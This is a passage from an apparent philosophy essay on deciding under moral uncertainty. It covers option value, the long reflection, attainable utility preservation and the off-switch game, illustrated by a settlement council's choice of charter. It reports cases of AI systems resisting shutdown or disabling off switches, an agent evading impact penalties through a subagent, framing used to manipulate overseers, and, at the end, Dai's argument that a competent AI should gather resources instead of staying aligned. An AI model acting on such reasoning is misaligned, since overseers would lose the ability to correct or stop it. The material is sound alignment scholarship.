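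Suppose the adviser simulated a council member's reflection many times, and 60% of the runs ended with the total view and 40% with the average view. It could enter 0.6 and 0.4 in the formula and get 64 and 60 again. These figures estimate how choiceworthy each charter is if there is a single correct answer that the member doesn't know. But if her values are under-defined, there is nothing further to estimate, and the weights only describe how her reflections tend to end. Gloor similarly says that in this case the moral parliament would be an ad hoc way of coping with indecision.

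As in Gloor's distinction between uncertainty and indecision, only ignorance gives the council a reason to keep studying the question. If the members' values are under-defined, they can commit to one view, compromise on Charter C, or vote. A member who prefers Charter B has then not overlooked anything, and the council mainly needs a fair way to decide together.

It is hard to tell which case applies. A realist would say that the scattered runs show only that the procedure is unreliable, since people also give scattered answers to difficult sums. Runs that all agree might share a bias. Gloor accepts that nobody sees the moral options with perfect clarity, and thinks someone with no firm convictions loses little by reflecting further in case there is an answer to find. Someone who already has a firm conviction and understands the alternatives would give something up by reflecting further.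 The adviser can record this uncertainty too, for example by reporting that it thinks there is a 70% chance that the charter question has a correct answer.

Gloor thinks that reflection doesn't reliably end on its own, and that at some point people have to commit to a view. That seems reasonable for a person choosing how to live. But a council that committed to a view in a permanent charter would also be choosing for the settlement's children, who might have committed to a different one.

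## Keeping options open while a question is unresolved

The provisional charter is attractive mainly because the council may know more by the time it chooses between Charter A and Charter B. Option value is the extra value a choice has because it keeps later choices available when one may learn something in the meantime. Economists worked out how to calculate it for decisions about land in the 1970s.

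### Wild land and perennial corn

A planner has to decide whether to develop a tract of wilderness. If she leaves it alone she can still develop it later, but she can't turn a car park back into a forest. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry in the same year, argued that this asymmetry gives preservation an extra value. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, present the argument as a model with two periods. It assumes that:

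- development is irreversible;
- the planner knows the benefits of each choice in the first period but not in the second;
- she will learn the second-period benefits before the second period begins, whether or not she develops the land;
- benefits rise in proportion to the area developed, so the best choice is always to develop everything or nothing.

Let *P* be the second-period benefit of wild land and *D* the second-period benefit of developed land. If the land is still wild when the second period begins, a planner who has learned nothing can only compare expected values, and gets the larger of E[*P*] and E[*D*]. A planner who has learned the facts picks whichever is really larger. The difference is the option value:

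OV = E[max(*P*, *D*)] − max(E[*P*], E[*D*]).

Option value (OV) is never negative, because the informed planner could always do what the uninformed one would have done. Even if development looks better on average for the second period, the planner should develop now only if the first-period benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than OV. This holds even if she isn't averse to risk.

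Fisher and Hanemann apply the model to a wild relative of corn that grows in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Because the plant is perennial, breeders might use it to produce a cheaper crop. In their partly hypothetical figures, developing the land has an expected future benefit of $3.111 billion, compared with $763 million for preserving it, yet the option value is still $328 million. A planner who ignored the possibility of learning more would develop the land for any first-period gain, but if she took it into account, she would require a gain of more than $328 million.

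Option value measures what learning is worth to a planner who keeps the land wild, so it differs slightly from the value of information. If developing now is so profitable that she should do it anyway, information about the plant is worth nothing to her, but the option value is still positive.

### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved a more general result in a 1967 note. If someone can get information for free before making a decision, the expected value of looking first and then choosing is at least as high as that of choosing immediately. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces similar arguments back to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician, and to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

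The charters show why the theorem holds. The adviser has a credence of 0.6 in the total view, so Charter A is worth 64 and Charter B is worth 60. Suppose a philosopher is about to finish a report that will move this credence to either 0.8 or 0.4, with equal probability.

| Report | Credence in total view | Charter A | Charter B | Better charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the total view | 0.8 | 82 | 50 | A (82) |
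| Supports the average view | 0.4 | 46 | 70 | B (70) |
| Average of the two cases | 0.6 | 64 | 60 | 76 |

If the council chooses before the report arrives, it must pick one column, and the best it can do is 64. If it waits, it can pick the better charter in each row, which averages 76. Picking row by row can't do worse than picking a whole column. The general proof is the same comparison with any number of rows and columns.

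As Torsell explains, the gain is above zero unless one option is best whatever the evidence turns out to be. A report that could move the credence only to 0.62 or 0.58 would have no option value for the council, even if the adviser found it fascinating, because Charter A is the best choice in both cases.

Under the theorem, we should expect true evidence to help more than it hurts, but it can still mislead us in a particular case. In *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, Pettigrew (2024) imagines someone who thinks sun, wind and rain are equally likely and plans to stay indoors. She learns, correctly, that it is sunny or windy, so she goes out. It is windy, and she would have been better off indoors.

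It also requires that the person maximize expected utility and update by the standard rules of probability, and that the evidence be true and tell her which one of a set of mutually exclusive possibilities is the case. Pettigrew gives an example where this last condition fails. A handkerchief is rose, teal or ochre, with equal chances. Its owner will say "rose or teal" if it is either of those, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. You can take a bet that gains 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 otherwise. Before asking, you would refuse, since the bet loses a third of a unit on average. But after either answer, if you consider only what the words rule out, you think teal is 50% likely and accept. So even though the owner's answer is always true, hearing it always leads you to take a bet that loses on average.

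Someone who allowed for how the owner chooses his words would avoid this, because she would infer from "teal or ochre" that the handkerchief is ochre. The same problem could affect a council that relies on an AI to choose which philosophical arguments it hears. Even if each argument is sound, the council could do worse by listening unless it knows how the AI chose them.

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* (2021), Wolfgang Schwarz describes cases in which information changes the value of the options. Reading a crime novel's plot summary, for instance, spoils the novel. A public inquiry into the charters could also change the value of the options if the uncertainty led families to leave the settlement. Schwarz also questions whether ordinary learning ever fits the model exactly, since people who learn something also learn that they have learned it.

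The theorem also depends on the decision rule. According to Pettigrew, rules that allow for aversion to risk or to unknown probabilities can lead people to turn down free evidence. One such rule finds each option's lowest expected value across the probabilities one takes seriously, then picks the option whose lowest value is highest. An adviser that can only place its credence in the total view between 0.5 and 0.7 might use a rule like this, and could not then appeal to the theorem.

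### What the council gains by waiting

If reflection were certain to identify the correct view, the council would adopt Charter A with probability 0.6 and get 100, or Charter B with probability 0.4 and get 90. Waiting would be worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 90 = 96 before subtracting any losses from waiting. Acting now is worth 64, so the option value is 32.

Reflection may fail. Suppose it identifies the correct view with probability *q* and otherwise leaves the adviser's credences unchanged. Waiting is then worth 96*q* + 64(1 − *q*), or 64 + 32*q*. If the delay reduces that value by 10, waiting is justified only when 32*q* is above 10, so *q* must be above about 0.31.

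The council might also lose the option or see someone misuse it. Early residents could take over the review and write a charter that serves themselves, for example. Let *r* be the probability of this, and suppose the result would be worth 20. Waiting is now worth

(1 − *r*)(64 + 32*q*) + 20*r* − 10,

which is more than 64 only if

*r* < (32*q* − 10) / (44 + 32*q*).

| Chance that reflection succeeds | Highest acceptable chance of losing the option |
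|---|---|
| 25% | None: the council should act now |
| 50% | 10% |
| 75% | 21% |
| 100% | 29% |

Even if reflection were certain to succeed, a one-in-three chance of a takeover would be enough to make waiting a mistake.

These figures still depend on how the adviser compares points on the two views. If a point on the average view counts *k* times as much as a point on the total view, the gain from certain knowledge is 32*k* or 36, whichever is smaller. The gain stops at 36 because the council would choose Charter B anyway once the average view's stakes were large enough. Learning would then help only if the total view turned out to be correct. So the adviser doesn't need an exact exchange rate to say that waiting is worth something, but it needs a rough one to say whether waiting is worth 10.

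### Whether anyone will learn anything

Philosophers have a poor record of settling questions by a deadline, so the council shouldn't assume that *q* is high. If the adviser thinks there is a 70% chance that the charter question has a correct answer, and a 50% chance that ten years of study would find it, *q* is 0.35. The expected gain is then 11.2, barely more than the cost of 10. If the question has no correct answer, study won't find one, although the council might still use the time to negotiate something like Charter C.

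Research can be useful without settling the question. The report that moved the adviser's credence to 0.8 or 0.4 was worth 12, even though it didn't settle population ethics. Progress on nearby questions may also help. If the planners learned that lives under Charter A would be much better or worse than they had forecast, they might agree about the charters while still disagreeing about the theory.

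Someone still has to investigate the question while the options are kept open. In the corn example, researchers learn what the plant is worth by studying it, and the land only has to stay wild while they do. A provisional charter without funded research or a review date is likely to leave the council no better able to decide than before.

Some things can only be learned by acting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher's result concerns information that arrives independently of the decision to develop. Perhaps nobody can tell how people would feel about life in a settlement of 100,000 until one exists. Waiting at 12,000 would then teach the council little about Charter A. The council would do better to run a reversible trial, such as building one dense district, and count what it would learn as a benefit of acting.

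### What disappears in the meantime

Waiting has option value only if the options remain available. If the settlement keeps growing by 5% a year, it will pass Charter B's cap before a twenty-year inquiry ends, too soon for the findings to help the council choose Charter B. The council would then adopt Charter A and end up with 54 points instead of 64, because the delay loses 10. Slower growth would give the inquiry time to finish, but the council would have to account for what the settlement loses by growing more slowly.

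Waiting can also have irreversible costs, so an argument for caution is incomplete if it covers only the irreversible effects of acting. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments, notes in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that the costs of a policy may be irreversible, just as environmental damage may be. If the council builds temporary housing for a population it is holding at 12,000, and that housing is useless under either permanent charter, it can't recover the money. Nor can people who spend their whole working lives under provisional rules get those years back.

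The adviser should compare the options that each choice would rule out. Adopting Charter A rules out Charter B. A provisional charter keeps both possible for at least fourteen years, though it uses up time and housing. Waiting therefore rules out less in this case. The council would have reason to conclude the opposite if the settlement depended on a river that a neighbour could claim while the council waited.

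### Who makes the later decision

The value of 96 depends on whoever decides later acting on what they have learned. Suppose future council members might instead be large landowners who would adopt Charter B whatever the inquiry found, because it keeps the settlement uncrowded. Their decision would be worth 60. If *g* is the probability that the later council follows the evidence, and the inquiry is certain to succeed, waiting is worth 96*g* + 60(1 − *g*) − 10. This exceeds 64 only when *g* is above about 0.39.

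Option value is smallest in futures with the worst decision-makers. Later generations will correct our mistakes only if they care about getting things right, and if they do, the future was probably going to be fairly good anyway. If cruel or indifferent people hold power, they have the same options but don't use them well. This weakens the argument that humanity can keep going in an uncertain direction because later generations can always correct a mistake. Averaging over all possible futures can hide this problem, because nearly all the option value comes from the good ones.

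The objection is most serious when present decision-makers could protect people from bad successors. If a council keeps every rule open to revision, a future tyrant can repeal the rule against slavery. It would be better to make that rule permanent, since the council has no serious doubt about it and an option to enslave people isn't worth preserving. The case for flexibility is strongest for questions that are open now and that later people will probably handle better.

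So the council might keep the choice of charter open but fix some of the rules for making it, such as giving newcomers the same vote as founders and requiring the inquiry to publish its findings. These rules would also be a form of lock-in, and future residents might have good reasons to dislike them. But if the council fixed nothing, it would be relying on the goodwill of whoever held power at the time of the review.

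### The long reflection

The largest proposal of this kind is the long reflection, one of the routes to a good future on Dai's list. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) quotes the Global Priorities Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, as suggesting that it might last tens of thousands of years and come before an irreversible decision such as whether to spread to the stars. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* credits the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord with popularizing the idea. In Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), humanity first makes itself safe from existential catastrophe, then reflects, and only then tries to fulfil its potential.

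Joe Carlsmith makes a related case in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He thinks people are deeply confused about some basic questions. One of his examples is that the universe may be infinite, which would break ethical theories designed for finite amounts of good and bad. If we are that confused, he argues, we could try to put future generations in a better position to answer them, since they will have more time and may be much wiser and better informed. He calls this "wisdom longtermism", in contrast to longtermism focused on the welfare of future people.

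Carlsmith borrows Nick Bostrom's image of someone digging a hole while a bulldozer is on its way. It makes sense to leave the digging to the bulldozer and spend the time on whatever has to happen before it arrives. On this view, philosophers today don't need to solve infinite ethics, but they may need to stop anyone from making a permanent decision that depends on it. Carlsmith also fears that people who overestimate how well they understand the universe will try to commit everyone to their own vision. He doesn't claim that his approach is perfectly safe, and he thinks people should stop hoping for a theory that guarantees safety.

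The economist Robin Hanson doubts that anyone could hold back irreversible change for so long. In the passages that *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes, he says that many small, local choices add up within a few decades to changes that would be enormously difficult to reverse. Preventing this for centuries would require far stronger and more intrusive global coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics does. *Long reflection*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, reports a similar objection, that nearly eliminating existential risk would probably require irreversible decisions about space, global governance and human enhancement, which the reflection was supposed to inform.

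A total freeze does seem unrealistic. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay on Bentham's Bulldog's blog, says that Ord never meant the long reflection as an exact proposal, and that stopping progress for a thousand years isn't tenable. It defends the narrower aim of reflecting before anyone transforms the universe. This aim answers part of Hanson's objection, because it lets languages and customs change while people postpone a few enormous decisions, though somebody still has to enforce the postponement.

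The time for keeping options open may be short. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, August 2025), MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third by 2100, meaning that a large part of what is now undecided about how well things go will have been decided. He expects most of that fall to come from causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. In a forum post about the essay, he lists possible causes, including institutions enforced by AI, a global concentration of power, and the first immortal beings. The estimate is his own judgement, and he isn't confident that these events will occur.

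*Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) also describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a short period of entrenchment turns into a longer one. For example, a world government that can keep itself in power for a while might use that time to find ways to stay longer. This is a serious problem for any institution meant to guard the reflection, and an expiry date helps only if the people in office can't extend it.

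Competition makes postponement harder, because whoever waits may lose influence to someone who doesn't. If a thoughtful country delayed settling space, a less thoughtful one could claim the best positions, and the delay would have reduced the options left. The risk depends on how far ahead a country is. In October 2026, Avi Parrack argued in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* that the United States appears able to slow frontier AI without losing its lead. Its real advantage, according to Forethought's summary, is about nine times as much computing power. A country without such a lead would need an agreement with its rivals to delay safely.

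Values may also drift during a long wait. If people change their minds because they have heard better arguments, the reflection is working as intended. But values could also change because of propaganda or because some groups have more children, and people may not feel that anything has gone wrong. A permanent charter would prevent some drift but also prevent improvement. It is hard to see how to block only the bad changes without already knowing which ones are bad.

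AI might make the reflection much shorter. *For A Deep Reflection* predicts that once AI can automate intellectual work, it could do an enormous amount of thinking in little time. Stefan Torges disagrees in part in *How long is the long reflection?*, which appeared in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter in November 2026. He thinks AI can speed up learning facts but not becoming someone with different values. For example, an AI might tell you that after enough reflection you would want to fill the universe with a certain crystalline structure, but hearing this wouldn't make you want it now.

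Torges concludes that people could finish reflecting in months only if AI systems did almost all of it for them. They would then give control of the future to versions of themselves shaped by thousands of years of reflection they hadn't gone through, whose values might seem extremely alien to them. He allows that AI could help a lot with finding moral facts, if there are any. For the council, *q* could therefore be high when a question has a correct answer and a fast AI researcher is working on it, while the residents still need decades to decide whether they can live by the result.

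### Attainable utility preservation

An AI that is supposed to preserve options needs a way to measure them. The council knows that it has two permanent charters to protect, but in most situations nobody has listed what to protect. Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed a measure in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). They worried that designers might give an AI the wrong goal and correct it only after the AI had done something irreversible.

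Attainable utility is how well an agent could achieve a given goal if it started pursuing that goal. The agent has a real task and a set of auxiliary goals, and it pays a penalty whenever an action changes how well it could achieve the auxiliary goals, compared with doing nothing. Let *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) be the reward it could expect on auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

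Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|,

where the sum runs over the auxiliary goals. The agent then tries to maximize

*R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Σ *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅),

where *R* is the reward for the real task and *λ* sets how cautious it is.

For example, suppose a robot has to get past a crate. It can push the crate into a corner, from which it can never retrieve it, or take longer and leave the crate somewhere accessible. Its two auxiliary goals are to have the crate by the east wall and to have it by the west wall. Treating each route as a single action:

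| Action | Task reward | East-wall goal | West-wall goal | Penalty | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Push crate into corner | 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 − 0.5*λ* |
| Take the longer route | 4 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 4 − 0.1*λ* |

If *λ* is below 2.5, the robot pushes the crate into the corner. Between 2.5 and 40 it takes the longer route, and above 40 it does nothing. The designers have to choose a sensible *λ*, but they don't have to tell the robot that corners are bad.

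Turner and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds, including one with a crate like this. It produced cautious behaviour even when they generated the auxiliary goals at random. This is promising for open questions, because an agent might keep useful options available without knowing which one people will eventually want. The formula uses an absolute value, so it penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. This matters because an AI might gather resources to keep its own options open, as Dai has warned. In one grid world, an agent penalized only for losses disabled its off switch, while an agent penalized for both did not.

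A follow-up by Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), used SafeLife, a set of larger and more varied game environments. With a single random auxiliary goal, the agent completed its tasks while avoiding many side effects. SafeLife's environments are still games, though, and a permanent charter is a much less clear-cut side effect than a crate in a corner.

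The method also has a loophole. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out that an agent could build a second agent to pursue its task for it, then restrict itself so that its own abilities stayed the same. The penalty would be small even if the second agent transformed the world, because the formula measures what the first agent can do, which is only a stand-in for what people can do. If an adviser's auxiliary goals concerned only the text on its screen, it would incur no penalty for helping the council adopt a permanent charter.

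Comparing actions with doing nothing causes a different problem for the council. If the population is about to pass Charter B's cap, an AI that slowed growth would keep both charters available. But slowing growth would also change what the AI could achieve compared with doing nothing, so the formula would penalize it for saving the option. The formula discourages an AI from destroying options but gives it no reason to rescue those already disappearing.

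Turner, Aseem Saxena and Tadepalli came closer to the economists' definition in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022). Their agent acts for a while on an imperfect goal and then learns the true one. They show that it should balance its score on the imperfect goal against its ability to achieve the goals it might later receive, much as the planner weighs development against what she may learn about the corn. Such an agent has a reason to slow the settlement's growth. But in their model the agent always learns the true goal eventually, and the council has no such guarantee.

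## Deferring to someone else's judgement

Keeping options open only helps if somebody eventually chooses well among them. An AI can leave the choice to another person, group or process, either by adopting their answer or by letting them decide what happens. It can let them decide without adopting their answer. A lower-court judge has to apply a precedent even if she thinks it is mistaken, but she can go on thinking so. The settlement's adviser could likewise tell the council that it believes Charter A is better, then draft Charter B because the council voted for it.

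Adopting another person's belief makes sense only if she is more likely to be right. There can be good reasons to let her decide even if she isn't, for example because she has the authority or will have to live with the result. An adviser that accepts a council's decisions without adopting its beliefs can keep saying that it disagrees. If it changed its belief to match each vote, the council would lose a second opinion.

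### Deferring about right and wrong

Someone who knows nothing about mushrooms should believe an expert who tells her that one is poisonous. It seems odder to believe that eating meat is wrong just because a reliable friend says so. Alison Hills discusses a case like this in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). She allows that the friend's word might give moral knowledge, but thinks it can't give moral understanding. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain why in her own words and work out what the same reasons imply about other cases. Hills thinks people should aim for understanding, because acting well includes acting for the right reasons.

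In *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009), Sarah McGrath (not the Matthew McGrath who wrote about suspending judgement) asks why moral deference should seem odd. If there are moral facts, some people presumably know more of them than others do, just as some people know more about mushrooms. Moral deference may seem odd because moral experts are hard to identify. People can check a forecaster's predictions against the weather, but they can check a moral expert's verdicts only against other moral verdicts.

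David Enoch defends deferring in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014). Suppose a man has noticed that he tends to support his country's wars and regret it later, while a friend usually judges them correctly from the start. If he ignores the friend's advice about the next war because he wants to reach his own view, he puts other people at greater risk for the sake of his own moral achievement. Enoch grants that something is missing in a person who has to defer, but thinks such a person should defer anyway.

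Enoch's argument seems even better suited to AI systems, because most of the harm from their mistakes falls on other people. But the argument depends on a judge with a good record, and the man can assess his friend's record only against the verdicts he later reached himself. Hills's point also matters in practice, because an adviser that learned only the verdict "don't farm crickets" wouldn't know what to do about shrimp and would have to ask again.

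### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when a robot has a reason to let a person switch it off. The robot moves first. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is good for the person, but only she knows how good the action would be.

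Suppose the settlement's adviser also runs its farms and could start a cricket farm. The farm is worth +10 if crickets' suffering doesn't matter morally and −10 if it does. The adviser is 60% confident that it doesn't matter.

- Doing nothing is worth 0.
- Starting the farm immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Asking a judge who is always right is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she blocks the farm whenever it would be bad.

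In general, let *A* be the expected gain from the cases where the action is good, and *B* the expected loss from the cases where it is bad. Acting is worth *A* − *B*, doing nothing is worth 0, and asking is worth *A*. Asking therefore beats the better of the other two options by the smaller of *A* and *B*, which is 4 for the cricket farm. This advantage is never negative, and it is positive whenever the action could turn out either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to Good's theorem about free information.

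The argument works only if the person's choice depends on whether the action is good. A robot whose switch went off at random would gain nothing by waiting. And a robot that is certain of what the person wants has no reason to wait unless she is perfectly rational.

Real judges make mistakes. Suppose the judge approves bad proposals and rejects good ones at the same rate, *e*. Asking is then worth

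*A*(1 − *e*) − *Be* = *A* − (*A* + *B*)*e*,

or 6 − 10*e* for the cricket farm. This beats acting alone only if *e* is below 0.4. To beat doing nothing as well, asking requires *e* to be below the smaller of *A* and *B* divided by their sum.

| Case | *A* | *B* | Best choice without asking | Asking pays if *e* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cricket farm | 6 | 4 | Act (2) | 40% |
| Same farm, adviser 99% sure | 9.9 | 0.1 | Act (9.8) | 1% |
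| Credence 0.6, but a mistake costs 1,000 | 6 | 400 | Do nothing (0) | 1.5% |

The last row matters for permanent decisions. When a mistake would be enormous, approval from an ordinary fallible judge isn't enough to justify going ahead, so the adviser should not build the farm.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it has to do and the toddler has poor judgement, so it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. When they model an error-prone adult, they assume she mostly makes mistakes about unimportant choices. That may be reasonable for booking hotels, but people can be just as wrong about high-stakes moral questions.

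Exaggerating a robot's uncertainty to make it more cooperative would make it more willing to wait, but worse at choosing what to propose. In the simulations, the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### Why nobody knows the error rate

A hospital can estimate how often a radiologist is wrong by comparing her readings with later biopsies. Moral verdicts have no equivalent check. Carlsmith notes that people can observe how ethical opinion changes and where it converges, but that this doesn't show whether the consensus is right.

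Inconsistent answers put a lower limit on the error rate. In one of Schwitzgebel and Cushman's disaster scenarios, 32% of philosophers chose the risky programme under one wording and 79% under another. If the risky programme is correct, 68% of the first group and 21% of the second were wrong, for an average of 44.5%. If the safe programme is correct, the average is 55.5%, and either error rate would be too high for the cricket farm.

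But the two programmes save the same number of people on average, so perhaps neither choice is a mistake. And we can't infer from a result about imaginary diseases how often philosophers are wrong about crickets. Consistent answers wouldn't establish the error rate either, since all the judges might share a bias. If the question has no correct answer, there is no error rate. The adviser could instead ask how often people's verdicts differ from what they would endorse after long reflection, but on Gloor's account those idealized values may be under-defined too.

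The two kinds of mistake can also happen at different rates. If *f* is the chance that the council rejects a good proposal and *m* the chance that it approves a bad one, asking about the cricket farm is worth 6(1 − *f*) − 4*m*. An AI that learned its ethics from human writing may share human blind spots, which would make *m* high. If the council approves every good proposal but also 75% of the bad ones, asking is worth 3. If it approves everything, asking is worth 2, the same as not asking.

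### Where the model breaks down

Even a tiny error rate can stop a robot from deferring. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes a robot, Rob, deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to have any value to her between −10 and 90. Booking immediately is worth 40, and asking an infallible Alice is worth 40.5. Here *A* is 40.5 and *B* is 0.5, so asking stops being worthwhile at an error rate of about 1.2%. Alice could mislead Rob more often than that if she mumbles, lies, or doesn't know what she likes.

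Rob still has no reason to avoid hearing what Alice thinks. If she errs 2% of the time, letting her decide is worth about 39.7. Hearing her answer and then choosing freely is worth 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever she said. An AI can therefore treat people's opinions as evidence and still refuse to let them decide.

Designers liked the off-switch game partly because it seemed to spare them from writing down exactly what people value. Neth objects that once people can send misleading signals, the result depends on the robot's prior beliefs about their values, which may be just as hard to get right. Carey (2017) had already shown in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that programming errors in the robot's model of what people value can remove its incentive to obey shutdown commands.

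The game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). In their example, an AI has some code for deleting a person's files. Only the person knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

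| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for permission, the person should allow the code only on version 2.0, and the average result is 1. Running the older code without asking and waiting only with the newer code raises the average to 1.75. Her permission is then more useful because she knows the AI asks only about the newer code. This holds even though she is perfectly rational and both of them want the same thing. Garber and colleagues also found that giving the person more information can make the AI defer less.

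The settlement is in a similar position. The adviser knows more about the forecasts, and the council may know more about what its members value. They would do best to pool what they know, but an AI may not be able to explain everything relevant in a form the council can use.

Critics of the game also raise the problem of fully updated deference. The robot waits because the person knows something it doesn't. It could learn the same thing by watching people and reading what they write, and once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to wait. A robot that expects to reach that point may resist being switched off now so that it can act on its improved beliefs later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge part of this, since their model makes the person's decision the robot's only source of information.

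People wanted the off switch in case the robot learned the wrong values. One reply is that they no longer need the robot to defer if its way of learning leads it to the right ones. On philosophical questions, though, they may be unable to tell whether the values it learned are right.

### When asking changes the answer

In the comments on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai and Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, discussed corrigibility at length. Shah was optimistic that enough overseers would care about getting philosophy right, with help from AIs that accept their corrections. Dai replied that in a fast-moving world such an AI might have to ask its overseer about many things, that the questions could corrupt her values, and that he didn't see what the AI should do then.

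Shah answered that the same thoughts would presumably corrupt the overseer if she had them without an AI. The overseer and the AI could develop a theory of how values become corrupted, and put off dangerous questions until they had one. He also expected careful overseers to tell the AI that they were worried about their values being corrupted.

Dai thought this relied on too many people being careful. If companies compete for customers, their AIs have to satisfy users who may not care about philosophy or risk. If the AIs answer to the companies instead, the people in charge gain enormous power, which can corrupt them too. An AI would have to understand philosophical reasoning well enough to tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones, or be able to reverse the damage later using a model of idealized humans.

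Shah asked why a corrigible AI couldn't help its overseer work out either of these. Dai answered that understanding philosophical reasoning is itself a philosophical problem, so the AI probably wouldn't help much unless people had already made progress. Shah saw no argument for this, and expected AIs to have a mix of abilities similar to humans'. But he accepted that it is risky to rely on AIs developing philosophical ability for reasons nobody understands, and he removed his optimism about corrigibility from his draft opinion for a newsletter.

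Postponing dangerous questions seems sensible when the decision can wait. But the AI has to recognize which questions are dangerous before anyone has the theory, and the council can't postpone questions about the June deadline.

Carlsmith's example of manipulation shows how this could happen even with well-meaning people and an AI that is trying to respect their choices. He gives three reasons why the AI may be unable just to ask whether some way of influencing people is acceptable:

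- the situation may be too complicated for people to understand;
- there may not be enough time;
- the way the AI explains the situation may determine the answer.

The adviser might predict that the council will reject the cricket farm if it hears how many million crickets will die each month, and approve it if it hears how much land the farm will save. If the prediction is right, the adviser effectively makes the decision by choosing which fact to mention. Mentioning both helps, but the adviser still has to choose their order and emphasis.

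The AI adviser could tell the council that its answer seems to depend on the wording, and let someone else write the question. It could also describe the decision differently to separate groups and report how much their answers differed. These steps would reveal the influence of the wording but not which answer is right, and they would work only if the AI could explain the decision at all.

Carlsmith considers this problem more urgent than many other philosophical ones. People may be able to put off decisions about space colonization until they have better AIs to help, but the AIs helping them in the meantime could manipulate them.

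### Choosing whom to trust

Deferring requires some initial judgement about whom to trust. One writer illustrates this with two copies of an aligned AI that must decide whether to cooperate with distant superintelligences they can never contact. One copy suggests doing whatever is best for their values according to the most reasonable credences and decision theory. The other asks what that means. They consider asking more copies of themselves to reflect, but they are already doing that.

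One of them then offers a very precise credence and defends its methods by saying that they work. The other objects that this assumes a standard for what counts as working. Finally they decide to look up what their developers thought and idealize those views, but they don't know what "idealize" means either.

The two copies may be better than any human at tasks with checkable answers. But their attitudes to rationality and good reflection help define what would count as a catastrophic mistake, and no test shows whether those attitudes are right. If the first AIs that people trust start with bad attitudes, they may pass these on to their successors.

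The settlement's adviser would face this problem if it were instructed to do whatever a wiser version of the council would want. It could predict what the members would say after a good night's sleep, after ten years of study, or after ten years of reading things an AI had chosen for them. They might choose a different charter each time. The adviser can't ask the wiser council which kind of reflection to use, because it has to choose one before it can identify that council.

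Carlsmith answers worries like this by saying that people have to take the next few steps well, without knowing the whole path. The adviser could defer for now to the council that actually exists, under voting rules that the residents accept, and let later councils revise the arrangement. People often trust institutions without agreeing on a theory of trust. This is a good answer for reversible decisions, but a weaker one for a permanent charter, which a later and wiser council couldn't correct.

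### When people are poor judges

Dai thinks humans are rather bad at strategy and philosophy. He worries that an AI that accepts correction would often have to accept it from people who are wrong about very important matters, and asks how anyone could justify this to an AI more competent than they are. In terms of the off-switch game, humans might be wrong too often for the AI to benefit from asking them.

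But human mistakes are not evidence that the AI is right. The council may be bad at population ethics, and the adviser may be worse while sounding more convincing. The council might also be better at noticing terrible proposals than at choosing between good ones. Suppose it rejects half of all good proposals but approves only 10% of bad ones. Asking about the cricket farm would still be worth 6 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.1 = 2.6, compared with 2 for acting alone.

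The council could improve its judgement by hearing from outside experts, publishing its reasons and giving itself more time. The adviser can tell the council when it seems to be making a mistake. If they still disagree, letting the council decide can be right even when the council is wrong, because people have a claim to govern their own settlement. That claim is weaker when most of the harm would fall on others, such as crickets or future children.

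### Dai's conflict between competence and alignment

Dai argues that the conflict may go deeper than disagreements about particular decisions. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Nobody has settled what values are or what could make moral claims true, so a philosophically competent AI should be uncertain about these questions.
2. On some plausible answers, the AI shouldn't always serve human values or intentions. If there are objective moral truths, for example, it should follow them when people don't. And if an agent's real values are the ones it would endorse after ideal reflection, the AI's real values may differ from everyone else's.
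3. A competent AI therefore can't be certain that it ought to be aligned with humans.
4. A competent human who was this uncertain should preserve her own options, by gathering generally useful resources and avoiding moral catastrophes until she knows more.
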